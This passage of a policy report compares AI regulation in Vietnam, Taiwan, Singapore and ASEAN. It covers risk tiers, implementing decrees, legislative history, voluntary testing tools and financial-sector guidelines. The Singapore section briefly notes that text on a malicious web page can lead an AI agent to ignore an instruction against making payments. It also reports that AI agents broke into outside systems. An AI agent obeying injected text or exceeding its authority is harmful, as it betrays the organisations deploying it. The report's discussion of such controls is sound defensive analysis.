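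The final law mentions general-purpose models in two articles, both about state support. Article 16 has the state invest in them as part of national AI infrastructure, and Article 18 gives priority to research on them and on language models for Vietnamese and minority languages. These articles set out a sovereign AI policy and put no safety duty on the companies that build the most capable models.

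Some general clauses could still apply to them. The rules on serious incidents cover every AI system and include events that are only likely to cause significant damage to cybersecurity or public order. If a foreign model broke into a Vietnamese company's network, the model's developer would have to act urgently to fix, suspend or recall it and notify the authorities. The law also prohibits disabling the human control mechanisms it requires. But no clause requires developers to test a model for hacking ability before release, so Vietnam would probably learn of a dangerous ability only after an incident.

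### Three risk levels

A system is high-risk if it could cause significant damage to life, health, people's rights and interests, national or public interests, or national security. It is medium-risk if it could confuse, influence or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. Everything else is low-risk.

Providers classify their own systems before putting them into service. For a medium- or high-risk system, they must keep a file supporting the classification and notify the science ministry through an online portal. A high-risk system must also pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements on risk management, data quality, records and human supervision. If the Prime Minister's list requires certification, an approved outside body must do the assessment. Otherwise, the provider can do it.

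If an American company offered a chatbot to people in Vietnam, the chatbot would probably be medium-risk. The company would have to notify the ministry, tell users that they are talking to AI and put machine-readable marks on any images, audio or video the chatbot generates. It wouldn't have to estimate its training compute. It also wouldn't need a contact point in Vietnam, because the law requires one only for high-risk systems. The draft of 10 October would have required one for medium-risk systems too. Without a contact point, the ministry may find it hard to enforce even the simpler duties.

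The final law is also less explicit than the drafts about how it applies to foreign companies. The 6 October draft covered foreign activities that affected users in Vietnam, wherever they took place. The final law covers foreign organisations "involved in AI-related activities in Vietnam". These activities include providing AI systems, so the law should cover an online service for Vietnamese customers, but a company that does no marketing in Vietnam might dispute this.

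If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the organisation using it must pay compensation. It can recover the money from the provider or developer only if they have agreed to this. A Vietnamese hospital that compensates a patient for a fault in a foreign high-risk diagnostic system could therefore have to bear the cost itself, unless it had negotiated a refund clause.

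Systems already in operation on 1 March 2026 have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in health, education and finance. Officials can request that a system stop operating before that deadline if it risks serious damage. New systems have no transition period. Baker McKenzie notes that officials can't enforce fines until the government issues a decree on sanctions.

### Decree 142 and Decision 33

The ministry put a draft implementing decree out for comment on 9 February 2026, three weeks before the law took effect. Three days later, the association BSA complained in *Vietnam* (2026) that the consultation was extremely short. The Prime Minister signed Decree 142 on 30 April and it took effect the next day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Vietnam*. The government released the final text on 7 May, six days after companies became subject to it, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation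 decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026).

VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) summarises the decree as covering risk classification, labelling, incident reports, controlled trials and state support. The government relaxed the deadlines for reporting incidents and let companies that publish AI-generated content choose how to display the label. Digital Policy Alert's *Vietnam* records that the government also dropped the February draft's local operations requirement. The decree ties high-risk status to a list from the Prime Minister, so a provider no longer has to guess whether its product might damage "national interests".

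The American groups still objected. BSA's *U.S. Business Community Concerns Regarding Decree Guiding the Implementation of the Law* (2026), the joint letter that invoked Resolution 57, asked for:

- a transition period of 18 to 24 months for new systems;
- the return of an exemption from penalties for first violations during the transition;
- public consultation on the high-risk list and later updates;
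- a statement that general-purpose AI isn't high-risk or medium-risk unless it has a specific use that is.

The letter also shows that several ministries wanted the list to include numerical thresholds, based on measures such as number of users, data volume or compute. This brought compute back into the discussion after the Assembly had removed it from the law. The groups opposed all such thresholds because they considered them a poor measure of risk. They proposed looking at how a system is used, which works for a loan-screening tool but gives little guidance on a model that thousands of companies will use in different ways.

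The Prime Minister's Decision 33, dated 30 June, lists 46 high-risk AI systems, according to MLex's *Vietnam releases official list of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Transport accounts for 31, ethnicity and religion for seven, education for three, healthcare and banking for two each, and litigation for one. The list has no category for general-purpose models, although a listed product could be built on one.

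The list took effect on 15 August. Morrison Foerster, an American law firm, gives September 2027 as the deadline for existing systems in education, healthcare and banking, and 1 March 2027 for all others. Existing transport systems, the largest group, therefore fall under the March deadline. Their operators had about eight months to comply after the list was published, because it came out four months into their 12-month period.

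### Stable rules or wide discretion

Shang's *Vietnam Draft AI Law* argues that Vietnam is building a predictable framework that will give investors confidence. The article, published on the website of a consultancy that advises foreign investors, described the 2025 draft. By December the fourth risk level, the AI committee and the 2027 and 2029 start dates were gone, so an investor who planned around that draft would have prepared for the wrong law. The argument is stronger now that the decree and the list are in force. A company can look up whether its system is high-risk, and the law protects its source code and model parameters when the company has to explain how the system works.

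The law also gives people some real protection. It prohibits exploiting children, older people and disabled people, and using deepfakes for harmful deception. It requires public agencies to assess the effects of their high-risk systems.

But the law gives officials a lot of discretion. It defines eight terms but not "national interests". It bans fake content "capable of causing serious danger to national security, social order, and safety", which officials could apply to political satire as well as to fraud. During inspections, companies must hand over training data and other information that officials consider necessary. The final law also drops two safeguards from the October draft. One gave legal force to the ministry's written confirmation of a system's risk level, whereas the final law offers only guidance. The other was an express right to challenge official decisions on classification,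 though general administrative law may still allow this.

The list limits this discretion for high-risk systems, but not under the rules on prohibited content. It also includes as many systems for ethnicity and religion as for education, healthcare and banking combined, which suggests that officials see social control as part of AI safety. The investor-friendly reading is probably more accurate for a company selling medical or banking software, but the broad wording matters more for a platform that carries political speech.

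Developers of frontier models have few specific duties now, but that could change quickly because the Prime Minister can revise the high-risk list without a vote in the Assembly. The Prime Minister could probably add general-purpose systems to the list if they met the law's broad definition.

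## Taiwan: how the Artificial Intelligence Basic Act was passed

Taiwan's parliament, the Legislative Yuan, passed the Artificial Intelligence Basic Act on 23 December 2025. President Lai Ching-te promulgated it on 14 January 2026 and it took effect the same day, according to the Presidential Office's official gazette (總統府, 2026). Nearly all the act's duties fall on the government. It has no penalties, like Japan's 2025 law, and no compute threshold, unlike South Korea's law.

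### From the first bill to the cabinet's draft

A group of 21 legislators proposed the first AI bill in May 2019, and the Taiwan People's Party (TPP) proposed another in September 2022, but neither became law. The copyright scholar 章忠信 (2026) tells this history in *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護*, an article on what the act means for intellectual property.

The cabinet, the Executive Yuan, started work on its own bill in 2024 and assigned the drafting to the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which is in charge of research policy. The council consulted industry, government and academia, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*. Digital Policy Alert reports that the council published a draft on 15 July 2024 and took comments until 13 September. In October the council sent the draft to the cabinet for review.

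On 26 February 2025 the cabinet moved the bill to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. It reasoned that the act would touch on national security and high-risk AI, and that the ministry already dealt with risk management and data governance. The digital minister, Huang Yen-nan, later told legislators that his ministry had revised some of the council's articles after two meetings, according to the financial news site 鉅亨網. The cabinet sent its bill to the legislature on 28 August, more than 13 months after the council published the first version.

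Legislators did not wait for the cabinet's bill. Two members of the Kuomintang (KMT), the largest opposition party, introduced bills in April 2024, and the TPP introduced a new one that September, according to the comparative study *KMT Legislators and the Taiwan People's Party's Caucus Artificial Intelligence Legal Draft*. Together, the two parties held a majority of seats. Public hearings and review meetings began in April 2025. In June, Ko Ju-chun of the KMT, as chair of the Education and Culture Committee, scheduled a review. Chuang and Wang reported in *Government, opposition legislators disagree over AI bill review process* that the government and opposition legislators disagreed about it. The cabinet's bill was still two months away, which probably helped the opposition shape the debate.

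The final text contains several clauses that came from legislators. The table follows some of their proposals, as 章 describes them.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name a lead authority | Six legislators' bills | Adopted |
| National committee under the Premier | Ko; Hsu Yu-chen | Adopted against the cabinet's advice |
| State to provide "fair use" and support for AI development | Ko; Hsu Yu-chen | Adopted |
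| New technology to have priority when laws conflict | Ko | Adopted, within the act's principles |
| Protection of intellectual property as a basic principle | Wan Mei-ling; later also Ko | Dropped |
| Disclosure and traceability in AI development | TPP | Dropped; a general transparency principle remains |
| Incentives for companies to share data | TPP | Partly adopted, as general support for industry |

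The TPP's disclosure clause came the closest of these to imposing a duty on developers. The ministry says it visited legislators to discuss their proposals and that everyone's efforts improved the bill. Its announcement does not include a vote count.

### The council, the ministry and the committee

The cabinet's bill named no lead authority, as is usual for a basic act in Taiwan. Legislators insisted on one, and Article 2 names the NSTC. The lead thus passed from the digital ministry, which had brought the bill to parliament, back to the council it had replaced ten months earlier. The council's chairman, not the digital minister, signed the promulgation order alongside the President and the Premier.

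The cabinet also resisted the National AI Strategy Special Committee. In a written report to legislators in May 2025, it argued that existing arrangements between ministries could deal with an emergency. The cabinet already had a coordinating meeting on digital law, run by three ministers without portfolio, with a working group on AI. Legislators were not persuaded, and Article 6 requires the Premier to convene a committee of experts, civil groups, industry representatives, ministers and local government heads. The committee oversees national AI policy and must hold an extra meeting if there is an emergency or major incident.

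In *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations*, Chuang and Kuo asked how the NSTC would carry out its new responsibilities, and whether it or the digital ministry should manage the subordinate rules. The act settles part of this. Although the NSTC is the lead authority, other bodies do most of the rule-writing. The digital ministry has to produce a framework for classifying AI risks, and each sector's ministry then writes rules for its own sector. The NSTC does the committee's staff work, and other ministries consult it on how to apply the act where existing law has a gap.

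### What the government has to do

The act sets seven principles for AI policy, including human autonomy, privacy, security and accountability. It also gives the government some more concrete tasks:

- **Review of existing law:** ministries must amend or repeal whatever conflicts with the act, and fill gaps, within two years of its taking effect, so by mid-January 2028.
- **Its own use of AI:** public bodies must assess the risks and adopt rules or internal controls.
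- **Liability:** the government must make clear who is responsible for harm from high-risk AI, and set up remedies, compensation or insurance.
- **Money:** it must budget generously for AI, within its means, and report on the results every year.
- **Work:** it must help people who lose their jobs to AI to find new ones.

Only the legal review has a deadline. The act doesn't say what happens if the government misses it, although legislators could press ministers about the delay.

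A ministry writes rules on AI as needed to manage risk in its sector, which leaves it considerable discretion. It must also help industry write its own guidelines. The government must restrict or ban AI "in accordance with law" where it harms people's lives, freedom or property, endangers national security, discriminates or misleads in breach of existing rules. Any penalty has to come from another statute.

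### What developers have to do

JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI regulation, concludes that the act imposes no obligations on the private sector. 章 also reads it as addressed only to the government. That reading is harder to reconcile with a sentence in Article 5, which requires an AI product to carry clear precautions or warnings if the sector's ministry, after consulting the digital ministry, finds that it is a high-risk application. TVBS News' *Taiwan passes first AI Basic Law to regulate technology* (2025) reported this as mandatory labelling.

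A product's maker or seller has to provide any warning on it, so this is at least a partial duty on private companies. But the duty doesn't apply until a ministry designates a product, and the act sets no fine for omitting the warning. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to do nothing yet except watch its own regulator.

The act has very few rules for developers of frontier models. It defines AI broadly, as a system that can operate with some autonomy and uses machine learning and algorithms to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It has no category for general-purpose models and doesn't require anyone to test models before release or report incidents. Foreign companies don't need a local representative. The article on liability exempts research done before a system is put to practical use, but the exemption ends when a developer tests the system in a real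 environment or offers it as a product.

Dividing responsibility by sector may also work poorly for these models. The financial regulator is the obvious authority when a bank uses AI to screen loans, but no single ministry is responsible for a model that can write, program and give medical advice, and the law doesn't specify which ministry should act first.

### Rules since January 2026

On 21 May 2026, four months after the act took effect, the Executive Yuan announced that it was establishing the special committee (Taipei Times, 2026). The NSTC is to draw up national AI development guidelines, which the committee will review. The guidelines will direct government policy, so they will affect companies only through what ministries do next.

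The risk framework matters more, because the sector rules are supposed to follow it. The Ministry of Digital Affairs was working on the framework and a data-sharing bill before the act passed. Its page on the act, *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, lists the framework, evaluation tools and data sharing as future work, but no completed rules. The economics ministry was also amending the industrial innovation statute to define AI products and services, and the health ministry was drafting a law on health insurance data.

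Ministries can't easily finish their own rules while the framework is unsettled, so the 2028 deadline leaves less time than it seems to.

### Asking the public about AI

While the cabinet was drafting the act, the Ministry of Digital Affairs ran a series of public discussions about AI. In May 2023 it joined the Alignment Assemblies, a project of the Collective Intelligence Project, an international non-governmental organisation that wants the public to help decide how AI develops. The ministry hoped the results would inform policymakers, according to its *Alignment Assemblies* page, which also mentions that the basic act was being prepared.

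The Ministry of Digital Affairs held two workshops in 2023, where participants discussed generative AI from the standpoint of individuals, affected groups and the nation. The ministry said the main conclusion was that policy had to address people's differing expectations about AI ethics, from the collection of data to its use. This conclusion is too general to tell whether any later rule followed it.

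The assembly of 23 March 2024 was larger and better documented. National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University organised it for the ministry with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. They used a method called deliberative polling, in which a sample of the public answers a survey, learns about the subject, discusses it and then answers again. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* describes the steps:

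- The government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies.
- The organisers selected participants to match the population by gender, age and place of residence, and recruited some digital professionals separately.
- On the day, 447 people joined 44 online groups, 12 of them for people who worked in digital jobs.
- They watched short videos, read material that seven experts had reviewed, and put questions to a panel of eight specialists.

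Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, adds that 436 people stayed to the end and completed both surveys.

Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, has called the method a "lottocracy". The ministry's own figures contradict Tang's claim that the 447 participants mirrored the population by education and occupation as well as by gender and residence. More than a third had a postgraduate degree and only 11.7% had no higher education. About 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, although the organisers had aimed for 53.6%, the share among workers nationally. Fewer than 1% of the people who received a message replied, and those who did were presumably more interested in technology than most.

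The organisers asked participants how large online platforms should use AI to deal with false information. They didn't ask about the draft basic act or the risks of frontier models.

| Proposal | Support after discussion | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms bear the main responsibility | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| The government bears the main responsibility | 86.2% | −1.0 |
| Large fines for platforms that harm information integrity | 85.5% | −4.4 |
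| Suspend AI systems that break the standards until they are fixed | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| Platforms require users to label AI-generated content | 89.7% | −2.5 |
| Platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 55.6% | −27.5 |

Large majorities gave the main responsibility to both platforms and the government, so people didn't really have to choose between self-regulation and regulation in the survey. Liu's summary mentions the 85% who favoured self-regulation, but not the equally large majority who favoured fines. Discussion made people somewhat more cautious about most of the proposals, and much more cautious about forcing platforms to disclose their algorithms. That shift is perhaps the best evidence that the discussion did something an ordinary poll would not have.

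### Whether the recommendations reached a rule

On 17 April 2024 the ministry met Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It asked them about detecting AI-generated content and about submitting their language models to its AI evaluation centre, which had opened in December 2023. All four were positive about submitting models, and Meta and OpenAI gave preliminary agreement. The arrangement was voluntary. The basic act, passed later, requires the ministry to provide or recommend evaluation tools but doesn't require developers to submit models.

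If the assembly led to any binding rule, it was probably the anti-fraud act, which the legislature passed in July 2024. The act makes online advertising platforms responsible for keeping out fraudulent advertisements and requires advertisements to disclose deepfaked images of people. The ministry reported that the assembly's results "correspond to" the cabinet's draft of the act, but not that they caused it, and the government had its own reasons to act against fraud. Tang describes the assembly as a way to steer how platforms recommend advertisements, yet advertising is not part of any of its four official topics. The labelling proposal in the survey was also much broader than the act's disclosure rule, since it covered whatever users post.

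The link to the basic act is even weaker. Its transparency principle calls for suitable disclosure or labelling of AI output, which participants would have liked, but such principles are common in AI policy everywhere. The act doesn't include the fines and suspensions they supported. Some participants had also wanted citizens, not only experts, to help make the rules. Article 5 requires consultation on evaluation tools with interest groups, industry, scholars, social groups and legal experts, but doesn't mention randomly selected citizens.

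### Arguments over a law of principles

Ko argued for the act largely by pointing to industry's needs. TVBS News reported that he urged faster work on the legal framework to deal with the sector's systemic problems. He also told the digital minister that the government's ten AI infrastructure projects couldn't properly go ahead without an overarching basic act. Some of his clauses would help developers directly. But a legislator's view of what companies need is weaker evidence than the companies' own submissions, and companies' interests differ, as those of AI firms and publishers do on copyright law.

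Legislators also brought rights holders' complaints to parliament. Fan Yun's bill cited news and publishing organisations abroad that accused AI developers of training on their work without fair payment. Wan's bill quoted the economics ministry's intellectual property office, which had said in 2023 that copying large numbers of works to train a model requires the owners' permission. The final act mentions intellectual property once, in an article on the quality of training data.

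章 objects most to Article 11, which tells the government to provide "fair use" for AI development and to favour new technology when laws conflict. Fair use lets people use a copyrighted work without permission. In Taiwan it depends on the copyright statute and the courts, so he argues the government has no power to provide it. He also doubts that a basic act can override more specific laws. The National Central Library, for instance, receives every graduate thesis and must let visitors read it, even if the author objects. If Article 11 took priority, the library might claim a right to train a language model on those theses. 章 thinks the act's own principles rule this out, but the wording leaves it open to dispute.

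He is less troubled by the absence of penalties. He thinks the act's greatest defect is that it doesn't spell out people's basic rights in relation to AI, so it consists mostly of policy statements with little effect. This seems a stronger criticism than the lack of fines. A later statute can add fines, but for now someone harmed by an AI system can't cite any new right in the act when suing or complaining.

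The digital ministry defends the act as a balance between development and security, and as a foundation for later rules. It wants Taiwan to build on its strength in semiconductors by combining hardware with software, and it presents human rights and digital equality as the basis for that growth. Stanford FSI's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* is similarly favourable. There is also a practical argument for leaving the rules to individual ministries, since a hospital regulator knows more about diagnostic software than a central AI authority would. The case for the act depends on the ministries writing those rules, and no ministry has clearly been given the job for general-purpose models.

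## Singapore: testing tools and guidance in place of a law

Singapore has no general AI law. Its regulators write AI rules for their own sectors without a basic act, whereas Taiwan's parliament told ministries to write such rules. Singapore's government also offers voluntary frameworks and free testing tools. *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) compares this mix with the EU's single act and China's separate rules.

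### Who makes policy

The Ministry of Digital Development and Information, under Josephine Teo, sets AI policy. Its agency for media and technology, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), writes most of the guidance. Three regulators can also act under their own laws: the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the Cyber Security Agency (CSA) and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which is the central bank and financial regulator.

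Prime Minister Lawrence Wong announced a National AI Council, which he chairs, in his budget speech on 12 February 2026. It will run AI projects in advanced manufacturing, transport connectivity, finance and healthcare, according to The Straits Times' *PM Wong to chair new National AI Council* (2026). Berita Harian's *PM Wong terajui Majlis AI Kebangsaan baru* (2026) lists six other members, all ministers, whose portfolios include trade, health, manpower and transport. The government planned to bring in private-sector expertise but didn't say how.

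The council began as a body for economic growth. In October, Teo told Parliament that it also gave strategic direction on AI risks, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*.

### A framework for AI agents

IMDA has published model frameworks since 2019. The latest, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), is for organisations that deploy AI agents, whether they build or buy them, so it treats a frontier laboratory mainly as a supplier. Teo launched version 1.0 in Davos on 22 January 2026, and IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May.

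An organisation first works out what the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. An agent that can only read a customer database can do less damage than one that can change it, and an agent that controls a computer and browser can do almost anything an employee could. The organisation then decides how much the agent may do alone. Under the strictest arrangement, a person approves every action. Under looser ones, the agent stops for approval before significant steps, such as making a payment, or only before critical ones, such as deleting a database. Under the loosest, the agent finishes the job and someone may audit it afterwards.

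The framework also recommends testing agents before use, introducing them gradually, monitoring them and giving users a person to contact when something goes wrong. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously supervise every agent once an organisation has many of them.

Mondaq's *New Governance Frameworks Offer A Roadmap For Managing Risks* describes version 1.0 as a draft open for public comment. IMDA calls it a "living document", which companies could use from the first day, so unlike a decree, it never had a final text.

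IMDA wrote the first version with government agencies and companies. Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world’s first governance framework for agentic AI* (2026) describes the companies as large technology firms and assurance providers, which test AI systems for others. It quotes approving comments from Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and the testing firm Resaro.

Version 1.5 incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA thanks eight government bodies and 62 industry organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Mastercard and the banks DBS and OCBC. It names no trade union or consumer association, although one of the framework's case studies concerns an agent that helps screen job applicants.

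OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta aren't on IMDA's list either, but they may still have had a part in the text, because the list is incomplete. It leaves out the law firm Rajah & Tann, even though one of the firm's partners contributed some of the additions, according to the firm's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*.

Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce, which all commented on the agent framework, also help to build Singapore's testing tools through the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA owns. When the foundation started in June 2023, its leading members were these four companies, IMDA itself, Red Hat and Aicadium, an AI company that the state investor Temasek set up.

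The four main headings stayed the same between January and May, but the document grew from about 27 pages to 53. The main additions were:

- controls and activity logs as basic parts of an agent, alongside the model, its instructions and its tools;
- a section on risks from many agents working together, which IMDA had covered in January with two short examples;
- a distinction between companies that provide the platform for agents and companies that build applications on it;
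- checks on whether human reviewers are still paying attention, such as how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond;
- advice on choosing between kinds of control;
- a process for reviewing small changes, which can have large effects in a complex system;
- a warning that staff may forget how to do the work themselves.

The advice on controls is probably the most useful for safety. A company can tell an agent never to make payments, but text on a malicious web page might cause it to ignore that instruction. If the agent has no access to a payment tool, it can't make the payment even then.

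IMDA doesn't say who asked for each change, so nobody can trace a company's influence the way Sheehan traced Tencent's in China. The changes mostly help organisations that use agents, and none of them creates a duty to test a frontier model. In many of the new case studies, companies describe their own precautions. Workday, for example, reports that it tells users in a factsheet that its recruitment agent can't make hiring decisions. The factsheet is a sensible measure, but it isn't independent evidence that recruiters avoid acting on the agent's mistakes.

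### How AI Verify tests a system

IMDA and the PDPC introduced AI Verify in 2022 and made the software open source the following year. It is a toolkit with which a company tests its own system against 11 principles, including fairness, safety and human oversight. The process has four steps:

1. The company installs the toolkit on its own computers and loads its model and a set of test data. It doesn't have to give either to the government.
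2. The software runs technical tests. For fairness, it compares the model's errors across groups of people. For robustness, it alters the inputs and measures how much performance falls. For explainability, it estimates which inputs had most influence on the results.
3. Staff complete a checklist for each principle and record the evidence, such as a risk assessment or a policy on human review.
4. The toolkit combines the results in a report, which the company can keep private or show to customers.

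Suppose a bank uses AI Verify to test a model that screens loan applications. If the model wrongly rejects 10% of reliable borrowers under 30 and 4% of older ones, the fairness test will show the gap. But the bank has to decide whether the gap is acceptable, because AI Verify has no pass mark. IMDA also doesn't certify that a tested system is safe.

The original technical tests were for models that sort cases into categories or predict numbers, so they can't assess a chatbot's open-ended answers. In 2024 the foundation released Project Moonshot, which tests language models on standard sets of questions and helps testers attack them with hostile prompts.

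The foundation and IMDA then tried testing on real products. Their Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Changi General Hospital and the bank Standard Chartered took part. Each pair chose the risks that mattered for its application, designed tests and reported what it learned.

The results, published that May, were mostly about the difficulty of testing. The pairs had to work out what to test for each use, since a general benchmark is a poor guide to whether a hospital's summaries are accurate. They rarely had suitable test data and often had to create it. Testers who checked only the final answer could miss a fault earlier in the system, such as a search that retrieved the wrong document. Many pairs used another language model to grade the answers because people couldn't read them all, but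 that model needed careful instructions and human checks.

The participants were volunteers, so the pilot can't show how safe generative AI products are in general. It also tested applications rather than the frontier models they are built on. For example, a hospital can establish that its AI summaries are reliable without learning whether the underlying model can break into a computer network.

Singapore is now trying to make AI testing a profession with standards. On 14 October 2026, IMDA announced a testing guide for AI agents and an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms, among other measures, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). MDDI had promised the guide in January, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Accreditation would help buyers choose a competent tester, but developers could still decide not to hire one.

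Singapore also has an AI Safety Institute, which takes part in joint tests with other governments.

### The Singapore Consensus

Some tests that a rule for frontier AI would need don't exist yet. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries, including the United States and China, met in Singapore to agree on what safety researchers should work on. The result, published in May, is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* describes the forum that produced it, which IMDA organises every year.

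The Consensus divides the research into three areas. The first is building systems that are trustworthy from the start, which includes specifying what people want and training a model to do it. The second is assessing risk, for example by measuring dangerous abilities before release. The third is controlling systems after deployment, by monitoring them and having ways to intervene or shut them down. The areas are meant to act as layers of defence, so that monitoring might catch a fault that testing missed.

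The document has no legal force and doesn't commit any laboratory to fund the listed work. Its value is mainly diplomatic and scientific. American and Chinese researchers can work on how to measure a risk even when their governments disagree about regulation, and better measurements would make a later law easier to write. Singapore has influenced rules more directly in its own region, where its model framework shaped the voluntary guide that ASEAN published in 2024.

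### Where guidance becomes binding in effect

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, has gone furthest in turning general principles into expectations companies can't easily ignore. MAS consulted on AI guidelines from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. In March it published a handbook and case studies developed with 24 companies, mostly banks, insurers and investment firms. It issued the final guidelines on 7 October.

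ASIFMA (2026), an association of securities and investment firms in Asia, supported MAS's objective of responsible adoption. Respondents wanted to know whether they could use their existing committees, how to handle AI built into other software, and when a basic policy would be enough. The final text settled two of these questions in ways that should reduce firms' work. A bank doesn't need a special AI committee if its existing arrangements provide adequate oversight. Basic rules, such as a ban on entering client information, are enough for low-risk uses like proofreading emails, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*.

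For other uses, an institution must keep an inventory of its AI systems and the people accountable for them, and assess the risk of each system. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stricter controls because an error can deny someone a service. MAS expects institutions to have oversight and risk management in place by October 2027 and the more technical controls, including testing and monitoring, by October 2028.

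MAS's guidelines rank below its formal notices, and breaching a guideline isn't an offence. But MAS can consider how well an institution follows them when it assesses the institution's risk, which affects how closely MAS supervises it. Banks depend on their licences, so they have good reason to treat guidelines as rules.

The guidelines also give MAS some indirect influence over frontier developers, because a bank remains accountable for AI that another company supplies. Before buying, the bank should consider how transparent the model is and what it would do if the model behaved unexpectedly. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that a bank should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service if it can't bring the risk within acceptable limits. A developer that refuses to answer questions could therefore lose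 customers. The effect is probably modest, because a single bank has little power over a large American laboratory and the alternatives may be no more open. MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on AI agents.

The PDPC's guidance works in a similar way. In July 2026 the commission issued guidelines on personal data in generative AI (Singapore Business Review, *PDCP sets guardrails for personal data in GenAI development*, 2026). The guidelines explain how it interprets a law it already enforces. That law lets it fine a large company up to 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore, far more than the 30 million won maximum in South Korea's AI Basic Act. But the fines are for misusing personal data, and a model can be dangerous without breaking any privacy rule.

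The CSA has tightened cybersecurity requirements for operators of critical infrastructure, and these apply whether a person or an AI agent carries out an attack. Parliament has also passed narrow laws on problems it saw as urgent, such as a 2024 ban on realistic fake content about candidates during elections.

The evidence on government purchasing is thinner. Before the public service deploys an AI agent, it considers which systems and data the agent can reach, what it may do and what would happen if it exceeded its authority. A supplier would have to build within those limits, so the limits probably act as conditions of sale. They protect the government's own systems but don't require the supplier to offer the same protection to anyone else.

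A new Digital Infrastructure Bill would license major cloud providers and data centres, according to Withers' *Singapore Business Updates* (2026). Frontier models run on this infrastructure, but the bill covers its security, resilience and environmental effects, not the models' abilities.

### The case against a general law

Wong argues that Singapore's economic advantage lies in using AI well and quickly, not in building frontier models. In his budget speech, he promised to review regulations and set up sandboxes, where companies can try out products under supervision. A broad law could slow adoption while giving Singapore little control over models that companies train elsewhere.

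Officials also believe that Singapore already has much of the law it needs. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* reports that Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How told Parliament on 7 October that many risks from agents are "extensions of existing challenges", and that current rules on risk management and oversight already apply. His argument is convincing for a bank's customer service agent, which has a regulator and an accountable owner, but less so for a laboratory that trains a model abroad and has no regulator in Singapore.

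Critics of voluntary testing object that a frontier developer can decline, and may prefer to if its results are worrying. Teo addressed this in her written reply to Parliament on 6 October, saying that the government asks frontier developers for information and access to their models but doesn't require it "because access to a model by itself does not necessarily give a complete picture". She added that a rigid requirement could lead companies to share less.

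The incompleteness of testing is a weak reason to leave it voluntary, because the government could also require safety documents and incident reports, as South Korea does for models that meet its criteria. The risk of losing developers' cooperation is a better reason. Singapore is a small market, and a developer facing a legal demand might provide the minimum or release its best model elsewhere first. The Japanese lawyers who proposed penalties in 2024 drew the opposite conclusion from a similar position, because they expected developers to deal first with governments that had legal powers.

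Teo herself said on 2 October that companies' safeguards are important but insufficient, partly because criminals can download open models and run them without supervision, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*. A duty on a few large laboratories wouldn't solve that problem either, which supports her emphasis on stronger cyber defences. Such a duty would still help with the most capable closed models, whose developers know things about them that outsiders can't find out.

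### What ministers have said since September 2026

Ministers have become more open to binding rules since AI agents broke into outside systems during the summer. On 17 September Teo compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations give passengers the confidence to fly. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she wrote. The comparison points towards legislation, because aviation safety depends on compulsory inspections and licences. But she gave no date and said the safeguards needed more research first.

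Teo was more specific in her reply of 6 October, saying the government is studying whether essential services and other high-risk uses need more rigorous testing, independently verifiable evidence that safeguards work, tighter controls on deployment and stronger regulatory oversight. It is also considering whether new arrangements are needed for reporting AI incidents. Teo said the government neither dismissed "catastrophic or even extinction-level" risks nor assumed that they would occur. But the measures under study would apply to uses of AI, so a developer could still release a dangerous general-purpose model without having it tested in Singapore.

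Wong wrote in September that AI must always remain under human control (AsiaOne, *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control*, 2026). On 12 October he called for an independent global body that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten requirements (Zaidi, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*, 2026). He supports stronger international checks on frontier developers than his government applies at home. This is reasonable for a small country, because a developer can avoid one market more easily than a rule shared by all the large markets. But it makes Singapore's protection depend on an agreement between much larger powers.

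On 4 November Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state, told Parliament that the government was working with industry, regulators and foreign partners on safeguards and standards for AI agents, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026). Her statement, like the earlier ones, included no promise of an AI bill.

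## ASEAN and four member states: a shared guide and national drafts

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has 11 member states. It has no power to make laws, and its guidance on AI is voluntary. Vietnam was the first member to pass a general AI law. Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand have been drafting their own rules, while the Philippines still relies mainly on strategies. None of these four is known to have proposed duties specifically for developers of frontier models.

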